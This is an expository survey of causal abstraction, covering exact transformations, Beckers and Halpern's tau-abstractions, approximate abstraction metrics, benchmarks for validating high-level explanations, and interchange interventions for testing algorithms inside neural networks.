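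The conflict disappears if we permit fewer interventions. If HDL were always low and nobody could change it, raising total cholesterol would always mean raising LDL, and total cholesterol would be a good causal variable. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that none of their examples of exact transformations would remain exact if more low-level interventions were allowed. So a macro-level causal claim is incomplete until we know which ways of producing the cause it covers.

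*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* treats high-level variables as causes in their own right when a transformation is exact, rather than as functions of the "truly" causal variables. This would not satisfy Kim, because the definition of an exact transformation only requires the models to agree about interventions and leaves open which level produces the effects.

### Why the map of interventions needs rules of its own

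The definition places two further conditions on $\omega$. First, it must be surjective, meaning that every permitted high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise a high-level model of a gas could permit cooling the gas below absolute zero. No low-level intervention would correspond to that, so the equation would not restrict its supposed effects.

The map $\omega$ must also preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's or be identical to it. For example, removing both light bulbs extends removing one of them, because someone who has removed the first can then remove the second without putting the first back.

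Rubenstein and colleagues give two examples of what can happen otherwise. They present the examples only as equations, which we can read as models of a room. Let $X_1$ be the heat from sunshine and $X_2$ the heat from an air conditioner, which is negative when the air conditioner cools the room. The temperature changes by $X_1 + X_2$ plus some other influences. The high-level model replaces $X_1$ and $X_2$ with their sum, the total heat.

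Suppose that an air conditioner always removes exactly as much heat as the sun brings in. If nobody intervenes, the total is always 0. If someone switches the air conditioner off, the total varies with the sunshine, and if they also block out the sun, it is 0 again. A high-level model in which the total naturally varies as the sunshine does can give the right probabilities for every permitted intervention, so that the equation holds, provided that $\omega$ translates "do nothing" as "set the total to 0" and "switch off the air conditioner" as "do nothing". But the model then treats an untouched room as one where someone has intervened. Requiring $\omega$ to preserve order rules this out, because switching off the air conditioner extends doing nothing, whereas doing nothing does not extend setting the total to 0.

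In the other example, doing nothing does translate as doing nothing. A heater supplies exactly 1 unit of heat, and the sunshine varies. Closing the blinds makes the total heat 1, and closing them and switching off the heater makes it 0. So $\omega$ translates these as "set the total to 1" and "set the total to 0", and again every probability matches. But you can close the blinds and then also switch off the heater, whereas you can't set the total to 1 and also to 0.

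Excluding this second case is more debatable. The total predicts the temperature correctly under every permitted intervention, and an engineer would happily use it. The high-level model lacks only a record of which interventions people can add to those already in place. People need that record to plan a sequence of actions, but not to predict what a single action would do.

Some details are always safe to leave out. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that dropping a variable gives an exact transformation if the variable affects nothing else in the model, or if no permitted intervention touches it and the model has no causal loops. For example, nobody can change the air pressure, so we can drop it from the model of the barometer and the storms. The outside influences on the needle and on the storms are then correlated, which is why low readings still predict storms. The smaller model still implies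 that pushing the needle down by hand has no effect on storms. The simple view of levels is right here, because the high-level model is just the low-level one with some details missing.

### When an average can be a cause

Averages are among the most common macro-level variables, and Rubenstein and colleagues worked out a condition under which one average can be said to cause another. Suppose that there are $n$ micro-level causes $W_1, \dots, W_n$ and $m$ micro-level effects $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$, with

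$$Z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij} W_j + F_i$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the amount that one unit of $W_j$ adds to $Z_i$, and $F_i$ stands for outside influences. The permitted interventions set all the $W$s at once, all the $Z$s at once, or both. The theorem is that the model with only the two averages is an exact transformation if every column of $A$ has the same sum.

As an example, let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the money a company spends on two adverts, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ its sales in two shops. Ignore outside influences, and take

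$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each unit spent on the first advert adds 1 sale in the first shop and 3 in the second. Each unit spent on the second advert adds 2 sales in each shop. A unit spent on either advert therefore adds 4 sales in total. If the company spends 3 on the first advert and 1 on the second, the shops sell 5 and 11, an average of 8. If it spends 1 and 3, they sell 7 and 9, again an average of 8. Average spending is 2 in both cases, so "average spending of 2 produces average sales of 8" is true however the company divides the money.

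Now suppose that the second advert has no effect in the second shop:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The columns sum to 4 and 2. Spending 3 and 1 gives sales of 5 and 9, an average of 7, while spending 1 and 3 gives sales of 7 and 3, an average of 5. Average spending is still 2 in both cases, so it no longer has a single effect on average sales.

The general result takes a few lines of algebra. If every column sums to $a$, then

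$$\bar Z = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}W_j + \bar F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}\Big(\sum_{i} A_{ij}\Big)W_j + \bar F = \frac{a}{m}\sum_{j} W_j + \bar F = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar W + \bar F$$

The last step uses the fact that the sum of the $W$s is $n$ times their average. In the example with equal columns, the coefficient is $4 \times 2 / 2 = 4$, so average spending of 2 gives sales of 8. Rubenstein and colleagues print the coefficient as $a/m$, which would be correct for the sum of the $W$s but not for their average. Applied to the average, it would give sales of 4. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give the correct coefficient, $an/m$, and the theorem holds with this correction.

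A column's sum is the total effect of one micro-level cause, so the condition requires every cause in the group to have the same total effect. In the earlier linear version of the cholesterol example, heart disease is the only effect, so each column has a single entry, 2 for LDL and −1 for HDL. The condition fails because these differ, and adding the two kinds of cholesterol together hides the difference. It also fails if HDL has no effect, since the entries are then 2 and 0.

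Unequal column sums are a problem for the plain average, but not for macro-level variables in general. In the example with columns summing to 4 and 2, average sales are always $2W_1 + W_2$, so a company could predict them perfectly by tracking this weighted total. But the weights are specific to average sales. Sales in the first shop are $W_1 + 2W_2$, which the weighted total predicts no better than the plain average did.

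The restriction to interventions on the whole group also matters. If the company fixes its spending on the first advert and lets spending on the second vary as usual, it affects the average without fixing it, so no intervention in the high-level model corresponds to what it did.

A macro-level model can leave out time instead of averaging over parts. Suppose two rooms warm each other. Each hour, the first room's temperature (in degrees above the outside air) becomes half the second room's plus 3, and the second's becomes half the first's. Whatever their starting temperatures, the rooms settle at 4 and 2 degrees. If someone holds the second room at 4 degrees, the first settles at 5. The equations $Y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y_2 + 3$ and $Y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y_1$ give the same final temperatures without including time. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that going from the hourly model to these equations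 is an exact transformation, and that the same holds for any linear system that settles down in this way under constant outside influences. The result also explains how a causal model can contain a loop, with each room's temperature a cause of the other's. The loop summarises a sequence of steps in which every cause comes before its effect.

### Loopholes in exact transformation

Beckers and Halpern thought the definition was on the right track but far too permissive. They begin with a case where it gives a sensible result. A campaign can run either or both of two adverts for a proposition, on which 99 people then vote. The low-level model has a variable for each advert, each vote and the total. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with totals for three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters and young singles, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won. If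 the groups cast 20, 15 and 16 votes in favour, the proposition wins with 51, regardless of which 20 people in the first group supported it. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one as long as the permitted interventions are only on the adverts.

It matters that nobody can intervene on a single voter, because forcing one person in the first group to vote in favour neither sets the group's total nor leaves it unaffected. The total could still be anywhere from 1 to 33. The same is true of fixing the spending on one of two adverts.

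The definition goes wrong when particular probabilities let two models satisfy it even though their causal relations don't correspond. Suppose that in the low-level model an alarm sounds whenever there is a fire, and in the high-level model the alarm never sounds. If fires have probability zero and no interventions are allowed, both models imply that there will be no fire and no alarm, so one is an exact transformation of the other. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives further examples, including one in which the high-level model still qualifies after losing the causal relation between two of its variables. The definition can also still hold after rearranging which high-level values $\tau$ assigns, as long as those values are equally probable, even if the rearrangement makes no causal sense.

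Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to require that the transformation work for every probability distribution over the low-level model's outside circumstances. They call this a uniform transformation. They show that it is equivalent to having a third map, $\tau_U$, which translates the outside circumstances $u$ so that

$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

for all circumstances and all permitted interventions. Here $M_L(u, i)$ is the state that results in the low-level model from circumstances $u$ and intervention $i$, and $M_H$ is the same for the high-level model. The models now have to agree case by case. The silent alarm fails, because no circumstances in the high-level model correspond to a fire with the alarm sounding.

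Beckers and Halpern give a more extreme illustration of the problem. It uses any two models, however unrelated, and permits no intervention except doing nothing. If $\tau$ sends every state of one model to the state that the other is certain to be in, each model is an exact transformation of the other, so a model of an election could count as a high-level description of a bottle of gas. Their definition of uniform transformations doesn't exclude this case, although they say it does. The map $\tau$ sends every state of the gas to the same election result whatever the probabilities of those states, and $\tau_U$ can send all circumstances to the ones that produce that result. They exclude the case only at the next stage, by requiring that $\tau$ be able to reach every high-level state.

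### Deriving the interventions from the states

Uniform transformations can also connect models with different causal relations. Suppose that a switch controls a lamp in one model, while the switch and the lamp are independent in the other. In the first model, the permitted interventions set only the switch. In the second, they set the switch and the lamp together, both on or both off. If $\omega$ pairs interventions that set the switch the same way, the outcomes match, because the lamp ends up in the same state as the switch in both models. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, although turning on the switch alone would light the lamp only in the first.

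The trick depends on choosing $\omega$ separately from $\tau$. In this example $\tau$ leaves every state unchanged, so "set the switch" should translate as "set the switch", with no mention of the lamp. Beckers and Halpern therefore derive $\omega$ from $\tau$. They take all the low-level states in which the variables have the values that the intervention gives them, and translate those states with $\tau$. If the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain values, the corresponding high-level intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no high-level counterpart.

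In the voting example, suppose someone fixes all 33 votes in the first group, 20 of them in favour. The low-level states compatible with this translate into all the high-level states in which the first group's total is 20, so the high-level counterpart is "set the first group's total to 20". Fixing a single vote in favour rules out only a total of 0. No high-level intervention does only that, so fixing a single vote has no high-level counterpart.

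They also require $\tau$ to be surjective. Without that condition, a supposedly high-level model could be more detailed than the low-level one. For example, it could add a switch that is always on in translated states and makes everything behave arbitrarily when it is off. A $\tau$-abstraction is a model that meets these requirements and has the case-by-case agreement of a uniform transformation. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which does not require perfect agreement, also starts from $\tau$-abstractions because exact transformations are "arguably too flexible".

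A modeller can still leave awkward interventions off the list of allowed ones. Strong $\tau$-abstraction prevents this: it must cover every possible high-level intervention, and every low-level intervention with a high-level counterpart must give matching results at the two levels.

Some respectable high-level descriptions fail this test. Beckers and Halpern's example is an object near the Earth's surface, described at the low level by its velocity $v$, height $h$ and mass $m$, and at the high level by its kinetic and potential energy:

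$$\tau(v, h, m) = \big(\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2,\; 9.81\,mh\big)$$

Suppose someone sets the mass to 2 kilograms. Any pair of kinetic and potential energies is still possible with a suitable speed and height, so under the rule for translating interventions, the corresponding high-level intervention is to do nothing. But if the object previously had a mass of 1 kilogram, a speed of 1 metre per second and a height of 1 metre, the change in mass doubles its energies, from 0.5 and 9.81 joules to 1 and 19.62. The high-level model cannot represent this doubling. The energies do give a $\tau$-abstraction if the only permitted interventions set velocity, height and mass together.

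In another example, the correspondence fails because the high-level variables overlap. The low level is a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, and the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half must be black too. The intervention "set the upper count to 5,000" therefore has no counterpart at the low level, because no change to the pixels can achieve it and still leave the left count free to take any value.

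### Giving each variable its own parts

The strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions is constructive abstraction. It is a strong $\tau$-abstraction in which each high-level variable is computed from its own separate group of low-level variables, with one more group for any variables that the high-level model ignores:

$$\tau(\text{low-level state}) = \big(\tau_1(\text{group } 1),\; \tau_2(\text{group } 2),\; \dots,\; \tau_n(\text{group } n)\big)$$

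The averaging theorem gives a constructive abstraction because one average uses only the $W$s and the other only the $Z$s. The theorem about systems that settle down also gives one. The voting example becomes a constructive abstraction if we add the missing interventions, such as setting the votes of a whole group. The pixel counts do not qualify because they share a quarter of the grid, nor do the two energies, because both depend on the mass.

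In a constructive abstraction, each high-level variable must come from its own separate group of low-level variables, and the two models must give the same results for interventions. Total cholesterol and heart disease meet the first condition, since total cholesterol comes from one group (LDL and HDL) and heart disease from another, but the two models still give different results for interventions.

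Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and it is also the easiest to interpret. We set a high-level variable by setting the group of low-level variables that corresponds to it, and other high-level variables change only through causes that the model represents. This is close to the interventionist requirement that each variable have a mechanism that someone could disrupt separately.

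But it is too strict as a test of whether a high-level description is legitimate. Kinetic and potential energy both depend on mass, and physicists would not give up the concept of energy for that reason. Even the standard example of levels has this problem, because the temperature and pressure of a gas at a given moment both depend on the motion of the same molecules. A model can avoid the overlap by relating the temperature at one moment to the pressure at a later one. Features in a neural network overlap too, since several can depend on the same neurons, and researchers who want to apply the theory to AI models have had to deal with this. Beckers and Halpern themselves think some applications call for the weaker definitions.

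Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that, given a few minor technical conditions, every strong $\tau$-abstraction is constructive. If they are right, high-level variables that can be set in every combination must be built from separate groups of low-level variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive. It is hard to say whether these refute the conjecture, because Beckers and Halpern never specified the conditions.

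### The same square in category theory

Researchers have since proposed many more definitions, and according to Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, there is no consensus on which of them suits which situation. Lorenz and Tull bring many of them, including exact transformation and constructive abstraction, under one scheme by using category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with how processes combine. They treat a model as a way of answering queries, such as "what happens if someone sets this variable?", and every abstraction obeys one equation:

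$$Q_H \circ \tau = \tau \circ Q_L$$

This is the commuting square again. Translating an input and then answering the high-level query $Q_H$ gives the same result as answering the low-level query $Q_L$ and then translating the answer.

Lorenz and Tull distinguish abstractions by the direction in which they match up queries. An exact transformation goes upwards, from a specific low-level intervention, such as "set HDL to high and LDL to low", to its high-level counterpart. A downward abstraction starts from a high-level query with the values left open, so "set the total" becomes "set HDL and LDL". The models must then agree for every choice of values. For total cholesterol they don't, as the risks of 10% and 80% show. Lorenz and Tull argue that most definitions of causal abstraction are easier to understand in this downward form, although papers usually present them in the upward one.

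Lorenz and Tull also use the scheme to define mechanism-level abstraction, which is stricter than constructive abstraction. Both require the two models to agree about the results of interventions, but a mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule in the high-level model to correspond to a particular set of low-level rules. For example, if the high-level model has a rule for how the adverts affect the first group's total, some arrangement of low-level rules must reproduce that effect by itself. Lorenz and Tull prove which groupings of low-level variables make this possible, but leave open how often ordinary examples of abstraction meet the condition.

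## What if the correspondence is only approximate, or holds only for some interventions?

An exact transformation has to give precisely the right result for every permitted intervention. Engineers can get close to this because they choose the low-level details to suit the high-level description. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) simulate a small circuit that adds two binary digits. A wire counts as 0 if its voltage is between −0.5 and 0.5 volts, and as 1 if it is between 4.5 and 5.5 volts. The transistors pull each wire's voltage towards one of these ranges, so small differences fade before they can change the sum.

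*Approximate Causal Abstraction* holds that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, and uses El Niño as an example. Chalupka and colleagues had searched detailed maps of wind and sea surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific for a coarse wind variable with a definite effect on a coarse temperature variable. One of the temperature states they found matched what climate scientists call El Niño. But the coarse model's predictions were only close to the actual outcomes. The model could be exact only if all the wind patterns it groups together had the same effect on its temperature variable.

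### Measuring the gap

For an inexact model, the two routes around the square end in different places. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* measures how far apart they are, and in its basic definition takes the worst case:

$$d(M_L, M_H) = \max_{u,\,i}\; \text{distance}\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\; M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega(i)\big)\Big)$$

$u$ stands for the outside circumstances and $i$ for a permitted low-level intervention. If there are several ways to translate the circumstances, the definition uses the one that gives the smallest result. A score of 0 means the correspondence is exact. The user chooses the distance, so someone who cares about rainfall but not wind can give errors about wind no weight.

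Averaging a model's errors instead of taking the largest one can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose someone sets the average temperature of a room to 21 degrees, and we want to predict the temperature at a desk. A fan usually spreads the heat evenly, so the desk is at 21 degrees too. But 5% of the time the fan fails, warm air collects under the ceiling, and the desk is at 15 degrees although the room's average is still 21. Model A predicts 21 degrees at the desk and model B predicts 18. Model A has the smaller average error (0.3 degrees, compared with 3 for model B), but its largest error is 6 degrees, while model B is never off by more than 3.

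| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error when the fan works (95%) | 0 | 3 |
| Error when the fan fails (5%) | 6 | 3 |
| Worst error | 6 | 3 |
| Average error | 0.3 | 3 |

Model B has the smallest worst-case error, although it is never right. No single prediction could have a smaller one, because the two outcomes are 6 degrees apart and any prediction is at least 3 degrees from one of them. Likewise, in the invented cholesterol figures, two drugs that both produce a medium total lead to risks of 10% and 80%, so any model that assigns a single risk to a medium total must be wrong by at least 35 percentage points for one of the drugs.

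Another option is to measure how often the error is large enough to matter. Model A is off by at least 2 degrees 5% of the time, and model B always is. If only errors of 5 degrees or more matter, model A still makes them 5% of the time and model B never does. So which model is closer to the truth depends on what it is used for. Model A is the better choice for keeping an office comfortable, but someone storing medicine that spoils below 19 degrees might prefer model B's lower figure as a warning.

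*Approximate Causal Abstraction* gives a good reason to average a model's error over the low-level ways of carrying out a high-level intervention. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't mean to superheat one corner and freeze the rest so that the average temperature is 70°F, and it seems unfair to judge a model by that case. Averaging requires a probability for each low-level way, which we may know from how the heater works, but a different heater would give the same model a different score. The paper then takes the worst of these averages across all high-level interventions, so a model that is perfect at 99 thermostat settings and off by an average of 10 degrees at the hundredth scores 10.

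An approximate model can also be an exact abstraction of a slightly inaccurate low-level model. For example, we can reach the ideal gas law by first pretending that molecules are particles with frictionless, elastic collisions and then replacing their energies with a temperature. The paper proves that an altered low-level model that makes the abstraction exact always exists if each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, but the theorem doesn't require the altered rules to resemble the real ones.

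### Which average is the cause?

The choice of interventions can affect more than the size of an error. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a system in which it seems to reverse cause and effect. To make their example concrete, suppose a company operates in two towns. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be its spending on adverts in each town, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ its sales:

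$$Y_1 = X_1, \qquad X_2 = Y_2$$

Adverts produce sales in town 1 but have no effect in town 2, where the company sets its advertising budget equal to its sales. Head office sees only average advertising, $\bar X = (X_1 + X_2)/2$, and average sales, $\bar Y = (Y_1 + Y_2)/2$.

The manager of town 1 can run more adverts or offer a discount. Raising advertising $X_1$ by 2 raises sales $Y_1$ by 2, so average advertising and average sales both go up by 1. A discount that raises $Y_1$ by 2 raises average sales by 1 but doesn't change average advertising. This manager concludes that average advertising causes average sales. In town 2, a discount that raises $Y_2$ by 2 also raises $X_2$ by 2, so both averages go up by 1, while extra adverts change only average advertising. The manager there concludes that average sales cause average advertising.

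Each manager correctly predicts the result of every experiment they can carry out. If the other town's figures stay constant, each manager's model is even an exact transformation of the full system when only interventions in one town are permitted. Janzing and Garrido Mejia conclude that the direction of causation between such variables depends on which actions are available as well as on the system.

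They generalize this into a proposed definition of causation, based on a set of elementary actions. $X$ causes $Y$ if some of these actions change $X$ and preserve the relation between $X$ and $Y$, and all the others change the relation and leave $X$ as it was. Take a cigarette machine, for instance. Talking smokers out of buying reduces both the number of packets sold in a day and the day's takings, whereas a tiny change in price affects only the takings. By this definition, the number of packets sold causes the takings, although in each individual sale, inserting money causes a packet to come out.

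This need not mean that macro-level causation is relative to an agent's options. The two managers have nothing to disagree about once they see the equations for both towns, which imply the result of every action that either could take. Their conclusions conflict only because each leaves out the words "by acting in my town". "Raise average advertising by 1" is an ambiguous manipulation, because average sales rise by 1 if the company spends the money in town 1 and don't change if it spends the money in town 2. A constructive abstraction would have to get both cases right, so neither manager's model is one. On this view, the averages are poor causal variables, and there is no fact about which causes the other. Woodward's interventionism also counts interventions that nobody can carry out, such as moving the moon, so what one manager is able to do shouldn't determine what causes what.

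Some apparent reversals of causal direction come from changes in the system itself. In a rigid container, a gas's volume and temperature determine its pressure, while under a piston with a fixed load, its pressure and temperature determine its volume. Méloux and colleagues simulated both arrangements, and the ideal gas law worked well in each. The causal direction differs because the apparatus does, and everyone can agree on which apparatus is present.

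A hutch of rabbits in Janzing and Garrido Mejia is similar. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises the total eaten and leaves the amount per rabbit unchanged. When food is short, it lowers the amount per rabbit and leaves the total unchanged. They infer that the amount per rabbit causes the total in the first situation and that the total causes the amount per rabbit in the second. But one model covers both:

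$$\text{total eaten} = \min(\text{food supplied},\; \text{number of rabbits} \times \text{appetite})$$

The supply, the number of rabbits and their appetite are the causes throughout. Also, one of the two supposed causes is by definition the other divided by the number of rabbits.

The relative reading is harder to dismiss when nobody has the detailed model. Many policies could raise gross national product, and Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask which of them would count as an intervention on it if we want to know how it affects employment. Economists can't look up low-level equations to settle this. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that making the status of one action depend on which others are available "may be worrisome", but they see no way around this when inspecting the mechanism doesn't help. Even so, an economist can say which policies a claim covers, and the claim is then true or false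 for everyone, including people who could never carry out those policies.

### Explanations broken on purpose

Méloux and colleagues assembled ten simulated systems for which the right explanation is known, to find out which tests can identify a good high-level explanation. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, heat spreading through a material, a magnet, a gene network from a fly embryo, two electronic circuits, the 6502 microprocessor and a small neural network compiled from a known program. For each system, they wrote a low-level model, a high-level model and the map between them.

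They then broke the explanations, for example by replacing one logical operation in an adder with another, compressing the gas until the ideal gas law stopped working, or linking a gene's signal to the wrong cells. They scored the valid and broken explanations with more than thirty candidate metrics. Some compare outputs, some compare how sensitive the outputs are to each input, some measure shared information, and some compare the effects of interventions. After rescaling, a good metric should give a valid explanation an error of at most 0.10 and a broken one an error of at least 0.15. Only metrics based on causal abstraction did this reliably.

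Six further cases, built for the purpose, show why:

| Fault | What the system does | What the broken explanation claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A resource changes the final number of prey | The resource has no effect |
| Hidden backup route | $y$ is 1 if $m$ is 1, or if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 | $y = m$, and $a$ and $b$ have no effect |
| Wrong intermediate step | $m = 2x$, $z = m + 3$ | $m = 3x$, $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$ |
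| False intermediary | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 3x + 2$ | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ |
| States that never occur | $y$ is 1 if $m$ is at least 2 | $y$ is 1 if $m$ is at least 1 |
| Missing link | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 1.5m + 0.5$ | $m = 2x + 1$, $y = 3x + 2$ |

The false intermediary and the missing link use the same two models with their roles swapped. The models agree for every value of $x$. For example, when $x$ is 2, both give $m = 5$ and $y = 8$. But if someone sets $m$ to 9 and leaves $x$ at 2, $y$ stays at 8 in one model and becomes 14 in the other. A metric that only compares outputs on natural inputs therefore gives both explanations a perfect score.

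The metric that Méloux and colleagues propose, the causal abstraction error (CAE), is an average gap between the two routes around the square. In one version, the tester picks a high-level intervention $j$ at random, then a low-level intervention $i$ that translates to it, and then the circumstances $u$:

$$\text{CAE} = \underset{j,\;i,\;u}{\text{average}}\;\; D\Big(M_H(j),\; \tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)\Big)$$

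$D$ is the chosen measure of distance, and the high-level model has no $u$ because all the high-level models in the benchmark are deterministic. Another version starts from the low-level intervention and translates it upwards. The CAE averages over the high-level interventions too, so a random sample is enough to estimate it, whereas a sample may always miss the worst case.

On some trials the tester also assigns random values to the low-level variables that are irrelevant according to the explanation. Under the high-level model, this should change nothing. The step is needed to expose problems like the hidden backup route, which does nothing as long as $a$ and $b$ are equal, so $y$ follows $m$. Setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 0 makes $y$ equal to 1 even when $m$ is 0, and the explanation fails.

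The CAE detected all six faults, but without the random disturbance it missed the hidden influence and the backup route. Interchange intervention accuracy, a measure developed for neural networks, detected only the false intermediary and the states that never occur.

This is good evidence that observational fit is not enough, but weaker evidence for the CAE in particular, because the same team designed the metric and the six cases, and the CAE's interventions can reach every fault. According to the abstract, causal metrics are reliable only if they disturb the supposedly irrelevant parts. Most of the ten systems have no such parts, so the disturbance doesn't change their CAE. (The paper lists the logic circuit as one of two exceptions, but elsewhere describes it as having no such parts.) The evidence that the disturbance is needed comes mainly from the two purpose-built cases. In several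 systems, including the gas, the map also does little, because the low-level simulator already outputs the high-level quantities.

Whether all six explanations are wrong is also debatable. In the case where some states never occur, natural inputs only make $m$ equal to 0 or 2, and the two models disagree only when $m$ is 1. The "broken" explanation is therefore exact if the only permitted interventions are on the input. It becomes false once someone can set $m$ to 1 directly, as an engineer modifying the system might do.

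The gas is the clearest example of a correspondence that holds within limits. At a low density of 0.05 (in the simulation's units), the ideal gas law's error was 0.02 when volume and temperature determined the pressure. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the size of the molecules and their attraction, had an error of 0.01. As the density rose, the ideal gas law's error grew steadily while the van der Waals equation stayed accurate up to higher densities, and above 0.45 both had errors of about 1. But at low density, the van der Waals equation did slightly worse than the ideal gas law in the two other arrangements tested, though each figure comes from only ten samples.

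Méloux and colleagues prove that when one approximate model is built on another, their errors at most add up, provided that testers choose interventions compatibly at each level and use a suitable distance. For example, if a middle-level model describes the lowest level with an error of 0.02, and a high-level model describes the middle-level model with an error of 0.03, then the high-level model describes the lowest level with an error of at most 0.05.

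### How many tests does a rare error take?

An average is easy to estimate, but it can hide a rare mistake. Suppose that an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of interventions. The probability that $n$ random interventions all miss the mistake is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of finding it at least once, we need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

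A mistake on 1 case in 10 takes about 30 tests to find, and a mistake on 1 case in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

Méloux and colleagues checked this with small neural networks compiled from a program that ranks the symbols in a list. Their broken explanation failed only when the first symbol was the smallest, which happens once in $\ell$ cases for a list of $\ell$ different symbols. The number of interventions needed to find the mistake grew in proportion to $\ell$, close to their prediction of $2.5\ell$. That number depends on how rare the mistake is, and a deeper or wider network doesn't by itself increase it.

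They also report that about 30 interventions were enough to expose most of the broken explanations in the benchmark. That number may not be enough for other explanations, because it depends on how often an explanation is wrong. One that is wrong on 1 case in 10 has a 4% chance of passing 30 tests, but one that is wrong on 1 case in 1,000 has a 97% chance. The failure rate $p$ also depends on how testers choose their interventions. A mistake that is rare under random sampling may be common in the situations where people rely on the explanation.

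The CAE evaluates a system, an explanation and a map together, and takes the map as given, so someone can make the map complicated enough for a poor explanation to pass. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and even a very large number of tests would not remove it. Giving each high-level variable its own low-level parts and disturbing the parts that the map ignores makes this harder, but doesn't prevent it. A low error is therefore much weaker evidence for the explanation if the only reason to accept the map is that it produces a low error.

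### When nobody can run the low-level experiment

Scientists can seldom intervene on a real system as freely as on a simulation. City planners, for instance, may want to know how a 20% cut in transport emissions would affect air quality. In *Reproducing Fine-Grained Intervention Effects in High-Level Urban Air Quality Models*, Xie, Herrera and colleagues (2026) point out that such a cut is another ambiguous manipulation. Planners could achieve it by restricting goods vehicles in the morning peak or by reducing emissions across the whole fleet, but the two methods would leave pollution in different places at different times.

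Since nobody can test every pollution-control measure on a real city, researchers ask which coarse variables could support a causal model. Many models divide a city into square cells and give each cell one pollution level per time interval. The interval must be long enough for air in the streets to mix with the air above, which takes about 4 minutes. It must also be short enough that the wind doesn't carry pollution across more than one cell, because the model links only neighbouring cells. In a wind of 3 metres per second, air crosses a 1-kilometre cell in 5.6 minutes.

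Xie and colleagues require the interval to be at least five times the 4-minute mixing time, or 20 minutes, but shorter than the time air takes to cross a cell. They conclude that no interval works for 1-kilometre cells at ordinary wind speeds. With 5-kilometre cells and a wind of 3 metres per second, any interval from 20 to 28 minutes would work. The factor of five is their own reading of "much longer", and at that wind speed their conclusion about 1-kilometre cells depends on it. Air crosses the smaller cell in 5.6 minutes, so a 5-minute interval would be acceptable if it only had to exceed the mixing time. At 5 metres per second, air crosses the smaller cell in 3.3 minutes, and no interval works even without the factor of five. Modellers can avoid the upper limit by linking pollution sources directly to monitoring stations, but they then get no figures for anywhere else.

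One test of the approach used a simulated city in which unrecorded building work raised two pollutants at once. When a model ignored the building work, its errors for the two pollutants were correlated, which revealed the missing cause. To determine whether the data can settle a question about an intervention, the method searches for two models that fit the data about equally well, one with the largest possible effect and one with the smallest. If the two effects still differ as the required fit gets tighter, the method gives no answer. In the simulated city, it estimated the effect of a 20% cut in traffic emissions but gave no answer to another question, which the data could not settle.

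## How is a high-level account of a neural network checked against its internals?

Nobody can rerun a city with one quantity changed, but researchers can rerun a neural network as often as they like. If they suspect that a network follows a particular algorithm, they can test this directly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the usual strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first guess what the algorithm is and then look for where the network carries it out. The steps are:

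1. Write the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model, with a variable for each intermediate result.
2. Match each of these variables to a part of the network, such as a group of neurons.
3. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. Then run the base again, but overwrite the matched part with the values it had on the source.
4. Make the same change in the causal model, by giving the variable the value it has on the source, and work out the output.
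5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with many pairs of inputs.

Step 3 is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. The new values come from running the network on a source input, so researchers can use the causal model to work out which high-level value they should represent. If someone set a neuron to 7.3 at random, this would be unclear. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) build the map between the levels this way in *Causal Abstraction*. No such map exists if two inputs leave the matched neurons in the same state but the causal model gives the variable different values. The hypothesis then fails for that matching.

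Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps on which the outputs agree}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, and the score is how often the network and the causal model agree on ordinary inputs. Because the score measures agreement with the causal model rather than correctness, a network that makes mistakes can score 100% if the causal model makes the same ones.

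### A network that compares two comparisons

Psychologists test abstract reasoning with a task called hierarchical equality. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) also holds within the second. The answer is "yes" for two circles and two squares, because both pairs match, and for a circle with a square and a star with a triangle, because both pairs are mismatched. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work through a small network that does this task with each object coded as 0 or 1.

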